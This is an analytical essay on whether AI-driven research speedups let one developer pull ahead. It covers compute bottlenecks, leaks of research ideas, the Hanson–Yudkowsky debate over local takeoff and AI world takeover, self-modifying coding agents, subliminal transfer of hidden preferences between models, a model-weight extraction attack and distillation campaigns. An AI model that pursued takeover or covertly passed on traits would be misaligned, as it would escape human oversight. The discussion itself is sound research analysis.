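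Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure ε in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek to see how the mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. The companies shifted heavily towards compute, which implies an ε of about 2.6 and no ceiling.

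Whitfill and Wu then counted only experiments close in size to the best current models, since smaller ones may not be informative. Those models had grown enormously, so the compute for each such experiment had become more expensive, yet the companies did not replace compute with people. The estimate of ε fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra compute. Data from the same companies and decade thus led to opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones.

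Davidson has argued that the strict version of the bottleneck fits the history of the field poorly. As leading models grew, a developer's compute allowed fewer full-size experiments, but algorithmic progress did not slow down to match. With better algorithms, a model of a given ability also takes less compute to train, so each experiment needs less. In the equation above, C then grows along with H, and the condition for acceleration moves back towards an r of 1. He also doubts that estimates from small shifts in the mix of inputs can predict what happens when one input grows a thousandfold. The same doubt applies to estimates that favour acceleration, so an ε of 2.6 estimated from a decade of human research does not guarantee that labour could keep replacing compute if it grew to a thousand times today's level.

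How much experiments limit progress also depends on who chooses them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If a developer got the same improvement across all its research, it would in effect have more than twice as much compute for experiments. Eight tasks are a small sample, though, and a year-long project to redesign pretraining may call for a different kind of judgement.

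Older models did much worse when METR counted every cost. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that human progress there cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, much of it spent on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough for a gain of about 4% at the human rate. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two weaker models made no real gain. Opus 5.5 is newer than any of these, and the tasks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the models in the speedrun started from a program that people had already optimised heavily, which is closer to a leading developer's situation.

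OpenAI's staff survey gives a rough check on the strict bottleneck. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. If compute were the only thing holding researchers back, nobody would make that trade, because agents would add nothing. If output fell in proportion to compute, the answer would imply that agents multiply a team's output by at least 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The question was hypothetical, so it has the same weakness as a Slack poll, but respondents had to weigh the agents against the resource that is supposed to be scarce.

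METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold back progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the details. A year without a bottleneck would still be important, because at twice the old pace it would bring as much progress as two years used to. METR sees a significant risk that the pace will rise further.

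### One developer or several

Suppose a leader and a follower each gain 14 ECI points a year, and the follower is four months behind. The gap is then 4.7 points. If both double their pace and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 9.3 points. If only the leader doubles its pace, the gap is 18.7 points after a year, and the follower would need another 16 months at its old pace to match the level the leader has reached. So a speedup at only one company would pull it away from its nearest rivals within a year or two, even with no further feedback.

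Some evidence suggests that the acceleration is specific to Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. OpenAI's own version of the ECI shows leading models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). That is 17% more than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024, far less than a doubling.

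Both comparisons have problems. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. OpenAI's index and Epoch's cover different periods and may not use the same tests or models. Anthropic's figure also includes models it had not released. Outsiders mostly see its rivals' public models, so a rival that holds back its best models will look slower than it is.

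OpenAI's pretraining record suggests that at least its pretraining work also sped up in 2026, and its researchers rely on agents just as heavily. By October, the typical OpenAI researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, about 11 times as much as in May. Microsoft then tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data and reported a loss of 0.819, in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are directly comparable because both models divide text into tokens in the same way. At least three companies have therefore made rapid progress or reached similar levels, but only Anthropic has let outsiders examine how much AI contributed.

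Industry-wide averages can mislead here because they can accelerate even when no individual company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* showed this with revenue in spring 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined growth rate rose because Anthropic made up more of the total, which did not require either company to grow faster. Progress in the best available model could likewise speed up because a developer that was already improving faster took the lead.

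The most useful comparison would be between each company's rate of progress before and after its researchers began to rely on agents, measured on the same tests and with unreleased models included. METR has produced something close to this for Anthropic. OpenAI has published its pretraining losses but no outside assessment of their cause, and Anthropic had not published its pretraining losses by early December.

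## Whether research knowledge stays inside one developer

If Anthropic is improving its models faster than before because of better methods, its rivals can match that pace once they learn those methods or discover them independently. Research ideas leave a company by several routes, some much easier to block than others.

### How ideas get out

The simplest way for research knowledge to leave a developer is publication. In June 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need*. By June 2018 OpenAI had used it to build its first GPT model, four months before Google released its own well-known transformer model, BERT. Developers have since become more guarded about what they publish. In March 2023 OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its report on GPT-4, citing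 competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with colleagues who had worked on GPT-3. Anthropic released its first Claude model on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. A company can forbid departing staff to take documents, but they will still remember which experiments failed. California, home to most of the leading American developers, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

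Outsiders can learn some details of a model's design just by using the product. A language model scores every possible next token by multiplying a much shorter list of internal numbers by a fixed matrix. With enough sets of scores, an outsider can work out how long that internal list is, which is one measure of the model's size. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024). For less than $20, they recovered the entire matrix from two older OpenAI models through the company's public interface. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

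Research knowledge can also leave a developer through theft. Between May 2022 and spring 2023, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied hundreds of confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account. During that time he also set up an AI company in China. Google didn't discover the copying until late 2023. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026.

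Finally, rivals can make the same discovery themselves. On 20 January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published separate papers describing similar ways to train reasoning models. OpenAI had released the first such model four months earlier and kept its method secret.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of that model, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had taught o1 to work through a long "chain of thought" before answering by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI printed a few complete chains of thought as examples but hid them from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. It did not disclose the training algorithm,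 the practice problems or how it rewarded the model.

Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible next steps, as the Go program AlphaGo had searched through moves, or that a second model graded each step. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that neither had worked well. Its successful method was simpler. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and a program checks which are correct. Each answer's reward r then becomes an "advantage":

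advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 while wrong ones score 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek's starting model solved about 16% of the AIME problems, and this training alone raised that to 71%. After further stages of training, the finished R1 reached 79.8%, against 79.2% for the December version of o1.

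DeepSeek had published the algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. But it still lacked a strong enough starting model, and it did not know that large-scale training of this kind would pay off until OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model 69 days after the o1 preview, and released the full model, R1, with its weights and a paper, 130 days after the o1 preview. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. OpenAI also said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so independent discovery may not fully explain R1.

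OpenAI's real head start was longer than 130 days. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI researchers had told the company's board about a system called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters later identified Q* as the forerunner of the project that became o1. Counting from the first report, OpenAI's lead over R1 was about 14 months. Rivals had only rumours about the work for the first ten of those months.

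Researchers copied DeepSeek's method within days of its publication. By 24 January, a group at Berkeley had spent about $30 using reinforcement learning to teach a small model to check and correct its own reasoning in a number puzzle. Nobody could have trained a rival to o1 for that money, but knowing the method meant the group did not have to spend months on tree search first.

### Keeping a discovery or selling it

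In a 2014 post on the blog Overcoming Bias replying to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson argued that a team usually loses more than it gains by keeping its work secret. Teams that improve their software usually sell access to it, he wrote, which pays for their next projects and lets other people build on the improvement. A team that isolates itself stops others from using its gains but gives up the revenue that would have helped it grow.

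Yudkowsky thought that whether a developer keeps a discovery to itself depends on how much the discovery helps it make the next one. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume, he imagined a friend who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 of interest each year. The friend's income rises once and then stays flat. If the friend instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the investment grows by 4% every year. A discovery that speeds up further research resembles the second case, and selling it would let rivals' research compound too. He also expected competitors to share less if they saw themselves as racing to be first to a "Holy Grail" than if they expected their rewards to rise smoothly with their results.

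A made-up example shows when each of them is right. Suppose the owner of a discovery cares more about its lead than about profit. Rivals need twelve months to match the discovery if the owner keeps it secret, but only four if the owner sells products based on it. Suppose also that the revenue from selling would double the owner's research capacity. Secrecy is then the better choice only if it more than doubles the owner's lead over the extra eight months. If the discovery lets the owner's research capacity grow 20% a year faster than its rivals', eight months of secrecy add only about 13% to the lead, and the owner should sell. If the owner's capacity doubles every three months and its rivals' doubles once a year, the eight months multiply the lead by four, and the owner should keep the discovery secret. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger when a discovery makes the owner's research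 capacity grow much faster than its rivals'.

Yudkowsky proposed a way to test how much a company's products help it improve them. He guessed that if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, chips would double in power every 17 months instead of every 18. Hanson replied that a chip expert, Jed Harris, seemed to disagree. If Yudkowsky's guess is right, Intel loses little by selling its best chips. An AI developer has more reason to hold back its best model, because that model can do part of the research on the next one.

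Developers now sell their models while keeping the methods behind them secret, a compromise that neither man discussed at length in 2008. OpenAI charged for o1 from the first day while hiding how it worked. A developer can also use a model internally for some months before selling it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's recent acceleration came from models it had not released. Such a delay costs some revenue, but it keeps rivals from learning as soon what is possible.

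The need for revenue, which Hanson points out, still limits how long a developer can wait. Training a leading model costs far more than a small, isolated team could raise without customers or investors, and both want to see results.

### How large a single advance can be

Hanson's second argument, in the passage from his book that Muehlhauser reproduces, is that a local takeoff requires a very powerful set of innovations that one team finds first and keeps secret for long enough. He doubts that such a set exists. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, which he considers far too little. The world has nearly ten billion people, so he reasons that an AI able to take it over would need to be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person. That would take about 33 doublings, and more if the AI starts below human level.

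In their 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to understand intelligence. He thought one or two might be enough for an AI to pull ahead of everyone else, because a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second and a neuron at about two hundred. Hanson answered that rivals would have the same processors. If everyone can buy the same speed, one project's lead would have to come from an insight it kept secret.

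Hanson's evidence comes from the history of innovation. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that in every academic field, the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. The best locomotives improved mostly in small steps from about 1800 onwards. He accepted that AlphaGo was a larger step than usual, but thought it was within the range computer science had seen over seventy years. Citations are a weak measure of the size of an advance, since they count how many researchers used a paper, not how much it improved anything. A reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the sources Hanson cites support his claims less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

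Measurements from AI give mixed support to Hanson's view. The 82 improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun fit it well, since together they made training at least 22 times as fast, an average of about 4% each. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, accounts for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and attributes most of it to a single change, from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so experiments on small models greatly understate it.

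Hanson wrote in his reply to Bostrom that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference. He told AI Impacts that his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of single innovations that had a big effect on a system's performance. The transformer architecture looks like one such innovation.

A large innovation gives its owner a large lead only if others are slow to learn of it or to use it. The transformer did not produce a local takeoff, because Google published it. Google also had little reason to hide it in 2017, when nobody had trained a model large enough to show its full value. A reader of Hanson's reply to Bostrom objected that a new way of organising existing resources, such as the shipping container, can change the world quickly, but any shipping line could copy the container.

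A developer could also get far ahead without any large innovation. Suppose it finds ten improvements a month, each raising its systems' efficiency by 4%, and rivals take four months to match each one. It would then stay 40 improvements ahead, which compound to make its systems about 4.8 times as efficient as its rivals'.

Hanson would ask how one project could find small improvements so much faster than everyone else combined. In 2008 the number of improvements depended mainly on how many people were looking for them, so a small team was bound to lose. A developer with a small human staff can have a large research workforce if it runs millions of AI researchers, but its rivals can run AI researchers too. In his reply to Bostrom, Hanson argues more generally that feedback gives a project little advantage if it works almost as strongly outside the project as inside.

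### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic's handling of METR's investigation shows that one leading developer thinks it knows things its rivals don't. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any information that was not public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of them hard to describe without revealing what they contained.

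Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

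If Anthropic means this, it believes that its rivals have not yet worked out everything that is making it faster. That supports Yudkowsky, since some advances do stay inside one developer for a while. But it also believes that rivals could use the information if they had it, which supports Hanson, because a departing employee could pass on in conversation any secret that a competitor could use after reading a report.

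Companies also withhold information out of habit, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Redacting too much does it little harm compared with the harm that revealing a valuable secret could do. The redactions are therefore better evidence that Anthropic thinks it has valuable secrets than that it has them, and rivals may already know some of what it removed.

According to the passages of the report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic showed METR's staff the history of its algorithmic efficiency and records that attributed progress to particular employees. But the interviews excluded the most sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

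### When AI does the research

AI-run research could make secrets easier to keep. If AI systems propose the ideas, write the code and run the experiments, fewer people will need to understand the whole method, so fewer could take it to a competitor. This has not happened yet. OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the core ideas behind its recent models, so a rival can still learn a lot by hiring the right person.

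Rivals would also be using AI systems to look for the same discoveries. The number of discoveries a leader has that a follower lacks is roughly the leader's rate of discovery multiplied by the time the follower takes to match each one.

| Situation | Leader's discoveries per year | Time to match each one | Discoveries the follower lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI speeds up research | 12 | 4 months | 4 |
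| AI makes both four times as fast | 48 | 1 month | 4 |
| AI makes both four times as fast, but better secrecy doubles the time to match | 48 | 2 months | 8 |
| AI makes only the leader four times as fast | 48 | 4 months | 16 |

Faster rediscovery thus offsets the leader's faster research only if the follower's AI speeds up its work as much as the leader's does. There is little direct evidence on how well AI rediscovers other developers' methods. In METR's speedrun test, models found improvements much more slowly than humans, but they had no hints about where to look.

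A hint can save a lot of work, as happened with o1. A follower that learned only that a rival had succeeded with a certain kind of training could have thousands of AI agents try versions of it, if it had the chips to run the experiments. So although AI-run research may leak less often, each leak would be worth more. AI-run research also leaves a fuller record, so a hacker who copied the agents' logs would have every experiment, including the failures, while an employee who changes jobs remembers only some of them.

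## Whether an improvement to one AI system works in another

A leaked secret helps a rival only if it works in the rival's systems. Engineering designs usually work for whoever copies them. Anyone with a good workshop can build a pump from published drawings, and it will work about as well as the original. In 2008 Hanson expected improvements to AI to spread in much the same way, while Yudkowsky expected them to be nearly useless outside the system that produced them.

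### What the two men predicted

Yudkowsky distinguished what an AI has learned, which he called cognitive content, from the algorithms that do the learning. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's forecasts, collects what they wrote about both subjects. The AI projects Yudkowsky saw at conferences had so little in common that he thought two of them would need an immense amount of work just to exchange facts. He thought that even if two AIs had the same design, if each formed its own concept of an apple on first seeing one, whatever they later built on that concept would in effect be in different languages. He expected the same problem with algorithms.

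Hanson expected the variety of AI architectures to shrink, as the variety of car designs had since the days when some cars ran on steam. He thought architecture mattered little, so he attributed AIs' slow learning mainly to their lack of knowledge. He therefore admired Cyc, whose staff had been entering common-sense facts into a database by hand since 1984, and expected serious AI projects to import its contents.

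The review judges Hanson the clear winner on sharing and Yudkowsky the winner on Cyc. Today's leading language models share the transformer design and learn from much of the same public text, and none of them needs anything from Cyc. A better way to train transformers can help with speech and images as well as language.

Hanson was right about less than the review suggests. He expected AIs to share modules of knowledge, but no developer can take the knowledge of chemistry out of one language model and install it in a rival's. Developers exchange methods, software, data and whole models instead. Architecture also mattered more than he thought, as the transformer showed. Improvements now spread easily in part because everybody adopted that architecture.

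### Training methods

A rival can implement a training method in its own software from a description. DeepSeek's formula for scoring answers in groups, for example, works with any model that sometimes solves problems a program can check. But the same method can help one developer much more than another.

Gundlach and colleagues, who traced most of the gain in training efficiency up to 2023 to the transformer, measured how much compute various methods save by changing one component of a small transformer at a time. Most changes cut the compute needed for a given result by less than half. By multiplying the separate savings, they estimated that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design, but they measured only 7.9 times. The improvements partly overlap, so a rival that already has some of them gains less from copying another.

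They then trained both designs at several sizes. Most refinements since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

A short formula shows how this can happen. Suppose C is the compute that the old method would use, and a model's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one. The new method then cuts the compute needed by a factor proportional to

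C^(1 − a/b)

Suppose a model's error falls as a power of training compute, with exponent a before an improvement and b after it. If a and b are equal, the improvement lets every developer reach the same error as before while saving the same proportion of compute. If a is 80% of b, developers who use more compute save a larger proportion. Each hundredfold increase in the compute needed before the improvement makes the factor by which the improvement reduces it 2.5 times as large.

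The current version of the paper puts the gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 3,360-fold for a developer with a leading model's compute, down from nearly 7,000-fold in an earlier version. For an experiment of 10^16 arithmetic operations, which a modern AI chip can finish in a minute or two, the gain is about 20-fold. Between these two scales, a developer with a tenth as much compute as another gains about 2.3 times less from the same published methods.

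The transformer's efficiency advantage over LSTMs, which leading developers no longer use, grows with scale. A mixture of experts, a transformer that runs only part of its network for each token, is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any scale. If a method with a similarly constant gain leaked, it would help a small follower as much, in proportion, as a large one, whereas a method whose gain grew with scale would help the large one more.

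The follower might also fail to recognise an improvement that helps more at large scale, because small experiments understate its benefit. Similarly, a small foundry with the plans for a huge steel mill cannot use the design or easily test whether it is any good.

These estimates rest on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights and today's largest models have tens of thousands of times as many. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

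### Scaffolds

A scaffold exchanges ordinary text with the model inside it, so a developer can replace that model with another. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether improvements to a scaffold still help after the model is replaced.

The experiment started with a simple coding agent made up of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the software picked an agent from an archive. The agent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The software then tested the new version on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, and added that version to the archive if it could still edit code.

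By the end, the best agent could view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, try a problem several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Its success rate had risen from 20% to 50%. The researchers then ran two other models in both the starting scaffold and the improved one.

| Model inside the scaffold | Starting scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used during the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
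| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The improvements helped both new models, but unequally. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 10 percentage points, a third of the original model's gain, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40.5. Two models are too few to show whether a scaffold works best with models from the same developer. The scaffold also raised the score from 14.2% to 28.9% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages that was not used in the search.

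Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though newer and more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored slightly lower in the starting scaffold. A poor scaffold can therefore keep a model from using most of its ability, and a follower with a good model and a poor scaffold would gain the most from copying a better one. The gains in the table are large partly because Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a simple scaffold. Their best agent still scored below the best commercial ones, so a company that already had a good scaffold would have gained less.

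Copying a scaffold is easier than building from an engineering design, because the code is already the finished product. The search took about two weeks and a lot of paid model use, but someone with the resulting code could run it the same day. The procedure that found the improvements is harder to transfer. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that the part that tells each agent what to improve was written by people, can't be changed by the system, and suits only coding tests. A rival in another field could copy the procedure but would still have to redesign that part.

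### Data and training environments

Data can be even more portable than methods. A text file works with any language model, because each developer's software splits it into the tokens its model uses.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the value of better data and better methods. They picked one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using the combinations. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7.

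The gains from better recipes and better text were also largely independent. Adding one fixed effect for the recipe and another for the text explained 88% of the variation in scores. A better collection of text therefore helped old and new recipes by roughly similar amounts, as it must for gains to spill over between different systems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that much of what researchers have counted as algorithmic progress may come from better data.

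The gains could be smaller in leading models. The scores came from fairly easy multiple-choice tests, and Patel and Han think large models may benefit less from careful selection because they have room to learn from poorer text too. Their collections were also public, mostly selections from the same crawl of the web. A company's private data, such as records of how customers use its products or solutions it has paid experts to write, would work just as well in a rival's model, but the rival would need the files themselves, because it could not recreate the data from a description.

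Much of the newer training takes place in environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to check the results. For example, a task might be a broken program with tests that pass once it is fixed. Any model that can use the tools can practise in an environment, but the tasks have to be the right difficulty for that model.

Suppose two developers use DeepSeek's method with 16 attempts at each problem. A model learns from a problem only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If the leader's model succeeds on a quarter of its attempts and the follower's on 1%, the leader's gets this mix of results 99% of the time and the follower's only 15% of the time. An environment that suits the leader's model may therefore be of little use to the follower until the follower's model has improved on easier tasks.

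### Edits to the weights

Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) changes a model's weights, and a developer can save those changes and add them to another copy of the same model. This often works between closely related models too. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that averaging the weights of two image generators with a common origin can give a sensible blend of the two.

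Averaging the weights of two models generally fails if different developers trained them from scratch, even if the models have the same shape, because nothing determines which neuron computes what. For example, suppose two tiny networks each have two inputs, x and y, and two neurons. In one network, the first neuron copies x, the second copies y, and the output is the first minus the second. In the other, the first neuron copies y, the second copies x, and the output is the second minus the first. Both networks compute x − y. If their weights are averaged, each neuron computes (x + y)/2, but the weights from the neurons to the output average to 0, so the output is always 0.

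The neurons in a layer of 1,000 can be arranged in more than 10^2,500 orders. Researchers can sometimes match up the neurons of two similar networks, but rivals' models also differ in the number and size of their layers. Two models can therefore encode what an apple is in incompatible ways, so Yudkowsky's remark about the apple is roughly right for weights.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then used only the numbers to train a second copy of the original model. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The preference generally did not pass on when the second model had a different base model.

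Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that when teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves its weights towards the teacher's. The numbers acted like an edit to those particular weights, and the edit had little or no effect on a model with different ones.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is fragile even between copies of the same model. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on. Before training, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model named the wolf in about 9% of its answers. After LoRA training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure was about 50% with a medium-sized add-on but only 10% with a very large one. The 50% fell to 13% without the standard instruction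 that had preceded every training example. The effect disappeared when training changed all the weights. The researchers could not check this for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

An edit to a model's weights is thus useful mainly to developers who work from the same base model. That group can be large, though. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Qwen's share of newly adapted open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Developers who start from the same Qwen model can exchange edits, while a leader that keeps its weights private neither contributes to this exchange nor benefits from it.

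### What distillation passes on

Distillation works even when two models have incompatible weights, because the student learns from the teacher's behaviour. The follower sends the teacher many questions and tasks and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if the teacher shows it. It discards answers that are wrong or badly written, then trains its own model to predict the rest one token at a time, which makes the model more likely to give similar answers.

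The student learns more if it is trained on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a 70% chance of being the next word, "dog" 25% and "car" 5%. These figures show the student that "dog" was a reasonable alternative and "car" was not. If the student is trained only on the finished text, it learns that the answer was "cat" and needs many more examples to work out the rest. Some researchers use the word "distillation" only for training on probabilities, but rivals usually have access only to the text.

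Ways of working, such as splitting a problem into steps, checking a result, or deciding when to use a tool, transfer best from one AI system to another. DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen models on answers from its reasoning model R1, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
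|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

None of the students matched R1, and the smaller ones fell further short. Distilled models also tend to do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge, because the saved answers contain only a small part of what the teacher knows. They may do better on the benchmarks the follower had in mind than on other work. Distillation also doesn't automatically transfer the teacher's safeguards.

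Distillation also gives the follower only the teacher model's outputs, without the training environments or failed experiments behind them. The follower therefore learns less about how the system was built than an engineer would learn about a machine from published drawings. Epoch AI expects that developers will still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

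A student model seldom surpasses its teacher, because perfect imitation would only match the teacher and imperfect imitation adds errors to the teacher's own mistakes, which the student also copies. But a follower that can check answers can do more than imitate. Suppose each of the teacher's attempts at a certain kind of problem has an independent 40% chance of success. If the follower collects eight attempts at each problem and keeps only the correct solutions, it will have at least one for about 98% of the problems. A student trained on those solutions may succeed more often than the teacher does on a single attempt. The follower can also combine several teachers or continue with its own reinforcement learning.

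A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models distilled without permission don't reproduce the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. A distilled model that is better at one skill can still be worse overall, but a lead in a single dangerous field could matter.

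### The dispute over Chinese models

In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's advances rested on efforts to "free-ride" on American models (Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

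The alleged numbers had grown much larger by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude alleged | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | more than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
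| Zhipu | more than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Some of the companies allegedly used Claude for engineering work as well as training their own models on its outputs. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had it help with training environments and research on model architecture, and SenseTime had it write the software for distillation. A follower that uses the leader's model this way benefits from the leader's progress without transferring anything into its own model. Any leader that sells access to a model good at AI research is therefore also providing research help to its customers, including rivals.

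On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in a joint advisory (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, had dismissed an earlier accusation against Alibaba as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

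The ministry is right that the technique is common. American developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Sequoia Capital reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its own model. But Moonshot had released that model's weights, while Anthropic forbids the practice and does not offer Claude in China. The evidence for secret campaigns against Claude comes mostly from Anthropic, and outsiders can't inspect the traffic. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and cites the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

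The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much they helped. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it would have collected more than a trillion tokens. But some companies used many of their exchanges to grade answers or tidy up data, and each extra example of the same kind teaches a model less.

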